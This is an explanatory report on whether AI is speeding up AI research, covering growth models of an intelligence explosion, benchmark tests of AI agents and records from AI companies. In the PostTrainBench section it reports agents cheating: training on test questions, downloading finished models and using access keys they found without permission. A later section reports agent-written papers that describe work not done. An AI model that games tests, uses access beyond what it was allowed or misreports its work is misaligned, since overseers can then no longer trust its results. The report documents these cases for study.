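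This adjustment assumes that extra labour can partly make up for scarce compute. Labour might make up for more than assumed, because researchers with more time can choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. It might also make up for less, because new ideas eventually need large tests, and extra researchers would simply wait for the results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that an explosion is plausible if compute and labour are nearly interchangeable. If each is of little use without the other, an explosion requires ideas to get so much easier to find as software improves that even a fixed team of human researchers could have caused one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

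To answer this, they gathered figures on staff, wages, compute and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, a total of 27 yearly observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. From this they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where any value above 1 means that one input can readily replace the other.

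Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

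Neither result is strong, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Their staff numbers also included people who did no research. But the gap between the two results shows that the most important question is whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. More efficient software would not remove this bottleneck by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion.

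Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year in the largest training runs but only 1.5 times as efficient in small ones. If better algorithms help only when compute grows, a developer with a fixed supply of compute would eventually stop making progress. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected compute to grow, and they might look for different ones if it stopped growing. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and could get better at it.

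Even with a firm compute bottleneck, software progress could speed up sharply for a while. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a formula in which labour can only partly make up for a lack of compute. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. Progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find. If β is about 1, meaning that each doubling of software quality halves the pace of progress, the pace would return to today's level after about five doublings. If software now doubles in quality every 4.5 months, those doublings would take five months instead of nearly two years.

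Data might also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and coding by having models attempt tasks and learn from which attempts succeed, and the same method suits much of AI research.

### Tasks that resist automation

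Estimates of *r* usually describe what happens after AI takes over all of AI research. But some tasks may stay with people for a long time and become bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad describes. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which advances in one field of research help others and higher output pays for more research. They find that growth can still become explosive despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. This result depends on hardware and the wider economy as well as on software.

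Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies the software loop by itself. He objects that the standard model lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do at first. The human share shrinks as AI improves but never quite reaches zero.

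An explosion in this model requires AI to improve quickly in two ways. Greater efficiency lets the same compute produce more research on the tasks that AI can already do, and greater capability lets AI do more of the tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do soon limit progress. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same compute over more and more tasks. Each kind of improvement therefore has its own version of *r*, and both must be above 1.

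Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). The capability estimate relies on data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli also ran simulations that varied each input within its plausible range, and an intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of them.

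That figure is not the probability of an explosion in the real world, because the model leaves out the compute that experiments and training runs need. The model is more useful for showing that researchers should measure how fast efficiency improves. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the simulations, and published estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest gains did.

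### Parallel work and generation time

With *r* above 1, the standard model predicts infinite progress within a finite time, as Bostrom's formula does when recalcitrance keeps falling. In the worked example, this would happen after about 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, so the question is what would stop the acceleration and how soon.

Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many top AI researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments and make some discoveries in sequence. The standard model leaves out this limit, so a sudden increase in labour, however large, brings an equally sudden increase in progress. Economists have mostly tested these models on research that grew by a few percent a year, not on a workforce that grows a thousandfold. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an alternative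 in which the current quality of software limits how much extra researchers can add at any moment. His model is more realistic but harder to estimate.

Ord identifies another limit on growth, the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the *generation time*. The standard model treats progress as continuous, so every small improvement immediately speeds up the next one. In reality, a developer has to design, train and test a system before it can help build its successor. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Progress could still become faster than exponential, but it could never reach a vertical asymptote, where the curve would rise to infinity in a finite time.

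Reaching that point requires the generation time to approach zero quickly enough. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even though every generation is shorter than the last. The size of each generation's improvement matters far less, because even enormous gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

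Generation time is different from doubling time. The ninth doubling in the worked example takes about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months. Doublings could still be that fast on average, because one run could produce a system several doublings better than the last. Progress would then come in the large jumps that Ord warns about.

Eth and Davidson expect more efficient algorithms to keep shortening training runs and experiments. Developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one. Ord accepts that the time between generations could become much shorter but thinks it very unlikely that it could approach zero. Some self-improvement loops are already very short, since an AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system and soon stop producing gains. Designing better training runs takes months,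 and developing new chip-making technology can take decades.

He therefore finds it plausible that in an explosion, progress would first speed up as AI replaced people and generations shortened, then settle into steady exponential growth at a much faster rate, and finally level off as AI approached some limit. Such an explosion could still be dangerous, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

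### How close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues try to determine whether today's feedback loop is strong enough to speed up progress by itself. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as the point at which AI systems can accelerate AI progress without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. Progress today relies on companies hiring more people and buying more chips every year. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to begin before a software intelligence explosion could happen, but it could be too weak or too short to cause one.

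Cunningham and colleagues measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In recent years, research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For AI to replace growth in people and compute, those seven points alone would have to triple research effort. They calculate that each extra point would need to make research about 15% more productive.

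Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point of improvement in Anthropic's models raises its engineers' productivity by about 9%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the models improved by 16 points and the engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which the researchers think is probably too high. Self-sustaining acceleration would require a gain of 15% per point, which would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive. The researchers therefore conclude that AI has not yet crossed this threshold, but they warn that it could do so soon because each point probably raises productivity more than it used to.

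The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold. If the gain were tenfold and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the current gain of 9%. Faster growth in research inputs would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The 15% threshold is therefore only a rough guide to how far away self-sustaining acceleration is.

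Progress could also pass the threshold and then drop back below it. AI may be much better at improving some parts of a system than others, which would cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them almost free. Total cost falls by about half, and improving that process further saves almost nothing. Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

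An acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think the first one would probably involve tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics, while progress elsewhere stayed slow. It might later spread if AI researchers discovered, for instance, how to build systems that learn from far fewer examples.

### Gaps between the models and an intelligence explosion

Most of these models describe an explosion in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. Software efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence, but Ho and Whitfill note that even infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have little effect on the world. Ord suggests that such models may give a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent when that would help more. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency,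 in which case an *r* based on intelligence would be lower. Nobody knows how much an increase in intelligence adds to research.

Measures of capability can be misleading too. Ord points out that METR's measure of task length could rise to infinity if an AI system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task it tests. Such a system might still be unable to learn new skills on the job or come up with original ideas.

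Measurements of current progress cannot settle whether an explosion is under way, because returns may change as AI improves. Ord argues that an *r* above 1 today is only limited evidence for an explosion, because returns could fall before progress had gone very far. Returns below 1 could also rise. Even growth rates that increase every month, from 10% to 20% to 30%, would not show that progress was heading towards a vertical asymptote.

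The models also leave out most human choices. In the standard model, every gain in efficiency goes into more research, although a company could use the compute to serve customers or test for safety instead. Cunningham and colleagues list the decision to automate research among the things economists still need to model. They also note that politics could stop an acceleration that is technically possible, and that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

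Better data would narrow the range of estimates. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems for research, which is one of the main inputs to their model. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much a shortage of compute slows their work, and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies have enough compute to run the largest of these tests.

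## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

Controlled tests measure how much AI research today's AI systems can do. In these tests, AI systems have improved very quickly on tasks where a computer can score the answer, but they have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known record of this improvement is METR's measure of AI agents' *time horizons*, which Tadepalli used to estimate the returns to capability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates time horizons from more than a hundred software tasks.

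In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take people about four minutes, according to Anthropic. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete, called their time horizon, has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. Growth has been faster recently, and when METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR's latest estimate for that period is about 129 days (95% interval: 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

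Forecasts depend heavily on which trend is used. Starting from 12 hours in early 2026, the 50% horizon would reach a working month (about 167 hours) by mid-2027 if it doubled every 129 days, but not until early 2028 if it doubled every 196 days. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

METR is also running out of tasks that the best models fail. It estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. On tasks longer than eight hours, its reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes to be illegitimate, so the longest estimates are probably too high. By October 2026, METR had published no time horizon for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for unsupervised research, because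 someone still has to check which results are wrong.

### Research with a fixed score

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on post-training, a whole stage of building a language model. A newly trained "base" model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant, usually by training it further on good answers or rewarding it for successful ones. The agents worked with four small base models and seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and creative writing. For each combination of model and test, an agent had ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, to raise the model's score as far as it could. The agent had internet access but no starter code or training data.

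The table shows the average scores. The dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are when Anthropic released them, and the later dates are when the scores appeared.

| System | Date | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Base models without further training | | 7.5% |
| Base models with a few worked examples in the prompt | | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.1% |
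| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 with added research software | August 2026 | 44.7% |
| The original developers' own post-trained models | | 51.1% |

The August scores come from Clark's *Import AI 468*. The highest is for Locus, software from the startup Intology that organises an AI model's research, and it shows how much such software can affect the score. Locus also scored 51.6% on a variant of the test, but needed more than 4,000 H100-hours to do so. Clark expected an AI system to beat the human baseline on the standard test before the end of 2026. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) listed separate scores for three of the four base models. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% on one of them, Qwen3-4B, compared with 44.8% for the official version.

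The human baseline is not directly comparable with the agents' results. Expert teams built the official models with far more compute, but they were aiming for a single general-purpose model, while the agents could train a separate copy for each test. With this advantage, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one model to 89% on a test of using software tools, while the official version scored 67%. In the *TrainExplorer* results for Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.6 Sol's version also beat the official model at using tools, by 93.5% to 84%, but scored only 13.6% in creative writing, against the official model's 49.2%.

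Rank and colleagues found that agents sometimes cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of making their own, or using access keys they came across to generate data without permission. When an AI judge detected cheating, the run received the untrained model's score.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model a narrower test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not mean that real training runs would speed up as much. Comparing the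 models is more informative because they all started from the same code.

In another Anthropic study, published in April 2026, AI agents designed their own experiments on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The question matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute.

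The agents had much more working time than the two people, who would have put in about 80 hours if they worked 40-hour weeks. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The experiment is still stronger evidence than the code test, because the agents had to propose hypotheses and learn from the results.

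### Deciding what to try next

Research also requires judgement about which experiments are worth running. Anthropic tested this judgement using records of its researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then chose between each suggestion and the researcher's decision. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

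These moments favoured the AI because Anthropic chose ones where the researcher had made a mistake. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If that rate applies to Mythos Preview, about two-thirds of researchers' decisions would have to be of the weaker kind for it to match them overall. The improvement between models is better evidence than the 64% figure, though a Claude model judged both.

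*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI systems' judgement in choosing experiments. To separate this from programming ability, the AI system or human expert under test described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent always carried it out and reported the results. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts, and each allowed 40 hours on one H100 GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies, and compared the AI systems with the best expert attempt at each task.

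Researchers measured how much compute each participant needed to reach the same result. If an expert needed 40 hours of compute to reach a score and an AI system needed 20, the AI system's *compute multiplier* was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at roughly a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

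AI systems could ease the compute bottleneck by learning more from each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the model's estimated probability that better research judgement alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because their tasks used one chip and gave quick, clear feedback.

The same experiments show less dramatic progress when measured by the quality of the best models' final submissions, which has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both findings can be true because, late in a project, many hours of compute may produce only a small improvement. An AI system that finishes slightly ahead of an expert may therefore have passed the expert's best score much earlier.

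Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the AI systems' final submissions. They found many new combinations of known methods and some modified methods, but no newly invented components. The human submissions had none either, so the tasks may not have required any. The strongest experts, however, began by measuring how much results varied by chance and later ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

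TasteVal gave participants a problem, so it did not test whether AI can choose one. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, came closer by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers provided the reference answers after discussing their disagreements. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Most models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The sample is small, and nobody carried out the proposals to see whether the researchers were right.

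### Open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced *shadow evaluations*, in which an AI agent gets the main question from a good research paper that is not yet public and has to write its own paper on it. Researchers who wrote the original paper then grade the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

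The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. For each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model, and additional compute for experiments. The authors gave the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

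The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions about this had expected them to get stuck on errors. The original authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

The agents then abandoned those ideas after small, weak experiments. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for the AI model unspent.

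Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. This agent found better data, but spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. The results cover only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The team did not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. The team's core members include Kapoor and Narayanan, and the team acknowledges that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. It published the reviews and most of the records so that others could check its interpretation.

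A larger test in other sciences had a similar outcome. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their papers and to state what each would have to show to succeed. The subjects included quantum computing, plasma physics and machine learning for science. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups with no time limit, and none of the 135 resulting papers met all the scientists' conditions.

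Most of the papers were also untrustworthy. Lee and colleagues found that 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Newer systems did better, and 11 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its own results need independent confirmation. A paper also had to satisfy every condition to succeed, a stricter standard than many published papers would meet. The shadow evaluations found much less dishonesty, because the main agents caught the false results their assistants produced.

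### Why a fixed score flatters AI systems

An AI system with a fixed score can see immediately whether a change has helped, so it can try many variations and keep the best. Researchers at the frontier often have no such measure and must invent one. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of not having a score by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop was statistically significant, because there were only four tasks. The human experts had worked with the score available, so the AI systems were at a disadvantage in the comparison.

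People do some of the most difficult research before an AI system takes a scored test. They pick a question worth answering, decide what evidence would answer it, and usually make sure that progress is possible within the time allowed. Developers can train AI systems more easily on problems with checkable answers than on decisions such as whether to abandon a project after three months.

A system can also pass a test without doing useful work. SWE-bench gives models real software bugs and checks their repairs with automated tests. Human maintainers rejected about half of the repairs that passed, because the code was poor or broke project conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). A research team that accepted such code would have to fix it later.

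Productivity trials come closer to measuring what AI adds to people's work. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports METR's finding that AI models from early 2025 made experienced developers 19% slower. Anthropic notes that METR's research also shows that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The 19% result is a poor guide to today's systems, because time horizons grew about eightfold between early 2025 and early 2026, but it does show that AI models can score impressively on tests and still make people less productive.

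Scored tests may still cover much of what drives AI progress. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most advances come from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could greatly accelerate research while people continued to choose its direction. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research, but even a small share of such research could become a bottleneck.

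### A more decisive test

A better test would use a large random sample of questions that frontier developers had recently investigated, including those that produced no useful results. Two questions are too few, because an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail both a quarter of the time. Published papers are also a biased sample, since researchers tend to write up the projects that worked. The test would also need to let agents report that a question was not worth pursuing, which the shadow evaluations did not allow.

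Human teams who had not seen the answers would work on the same questions as the AI system, with the same compute. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell whether the system failed because it lacked judgement or because the problem was hard. Several experts would grade each result without knowing who had produced it, because one opinion is not enough. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

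The organisers would also have to publish every attempt. AI-written papers have occasionally passed peer review, but a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. In one case with public numbers, one of three papers written by an AI system and submitted to a 2025 workshop scored above the acceptance threshold.

Good reviews would not prove that the research was useful, so the organisers would then apply the findings to much larger models, where the agents' method for supervising strong models had run into trouble. They would also let the AI system use its findings to build a successor, and give that successor a new set of questions with the same budget. If it answered more of them than its predecessor, and its own successor improved by at least as much in less time, the AI systems would be speeding up their own progress.

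## Records from inside AI companies

Frontier AI companies' own records cover their actual research, which controlled tests can only imitate. The records leave little doubt that AI is speeding up the work. The size of the speedup is much less clear, because the companies mostly measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of computer time, which is easier to count than progress.

### Code written by AI

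Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into production in May 2026, according to Anthropic's June essay. The share had been in the low single digits before the company introduced its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines it can trace to Claude. The figure is probably slightly too low, because the tracing has gaps and ordinary software tools generated some of the remaining lines. By September the share had passed 90%, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026).

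OpenAI and Google also report that AI writes most of their new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) puts the share at 75% or more in all three companies. In March, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) had quoted 50% for Google. Google's code also runs its search engine, maps and email, so its figure is weaker evidence about AI research.

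If AI writes 90% of a company's code, its engineers would be ten times as productive only if they still wrote as much themselves as before and every line was equally useful. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in October 2025 that the actual productivity gain at that share would be less than twofold, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

Code per engineer has the same weakness. It stayed flat at Anthropic from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to Infobae, the figure for the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If lines of code tracked productivity, Anthropic's engineers would have become over five times as productive in about three months.

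METR (2026) calculated how much the eightfold increase in code would raise researchers' productivity if each new line were as good as an old one. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI does not speed up the other half, then under a standard economic formula their total output grows with the square root of their code output. Eight times as much code would therefore make them about 2.8 times as productive. Other formulas gave between 2.3 and 2.9. The same square-root rule would turn 45 times as much code into a 6.7-fold gain, so the estimate is reliable only if the assumption about quality is.

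Some of the extra code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes were probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

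### Staff estimates and research led by AI

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes low-priority extras like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026), which has run a similar survey, warns that people struggle to answer such complicated numerical questions accurately.

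Even an accurate measure of employee productivity would leave open how much faster AI itself improves. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require productivity gains about ten times as large as those it observed. Redwood Research's April 2026 post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions both the fourfold gain and this estimate, and offers a rough guess that progress would double once researchers worked about five times as fast. If that guess is right, a true fourfold gain would put Anthropic close to doubling its pace, whereas Anthropic's own estimate implies it would still be far from doing so.

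In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure, which Campbell (2026) described in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. On the scale it used, which Epoch AI designed, Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

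Anthropic's own models assigned these ratings. If the ratings are too generous, the 26% is too high, but the increase since February is still informative as long as the models used the same standard for both months. The share of work that AI leads is also different from its share of progress, because people may hand over the easiest tasks first. Bodkin and colleagues add that a person can supervise and approve a task without understanding it.

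A Claude model also judged how often Claude succeeded at the tasks staff gave it. A session counted as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one of these tasks, Claude took about two hours to find the obscure setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days. But people who check Claude's work less carefully will also correct it less often, so some or all of the rise could come from weaker checking rather than better work.

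### OpenAI's "research intern"

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself two targets: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had met the first. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision, according to Fortune (2026). Google has been vaguer about its timetable. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, predicted that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away".

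Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result. OpenAI's claim is believable partly because its definition of an intern is modest. The intern does not have to define the problem it works on, and AI agents have done well in controlled tests when somebody else defined the problem.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time, for every human workday. As recently as May, the agents' total had been lower than the people's. Running time measures effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours making a discovery. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher by agent use was consuming more than $600 of AI output a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

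Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that it had much more compute by then, so agents may not explain the whole increase. Success rates rose too, though an AI system judged which sessions succeeded and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

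OpenAI's most convincing evidence that its agents solve researchers' problems may be that researchers now ask colleagues for help less often. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Researchers would probably have kept asking colleagues for help if the agents were not solving their problems.

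### Bottlenecks

Code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. The company uses an AI reviewer to check every proposed change. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, all of which engineers had missed.

The easiest way to remove this bottleneck is for people to stop reading the code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore and that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world". Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code has grown and reviewers leave fewer comments per line. Less human review would also raise a company's measured level of automation.

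Choosing what to work on is another constraint. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue. At OpenAI, agents took on more of every kind of research work between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what they produced. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

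Safety rules can also slow research, though researchers can shift computing power to other models. In August, OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model to more secure computing environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers allocated more to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

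### An outside check on Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with internal data for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

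Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

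A doubling is much less than the staff poll or the code figures might suggest, and it is not an intelligence explosion. Whether it will compound is disputed. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that each gain in speed leads to another of similar size, which the growth models have not settled. Most of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on open-ended research may have been slower.

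### Reasons to boast and reasons to conceal

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, and METR itself was uncertain how to interpret much of what it saw. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, which is a sensible reason, and also an alarming one if the methods it withheld really are valuable.

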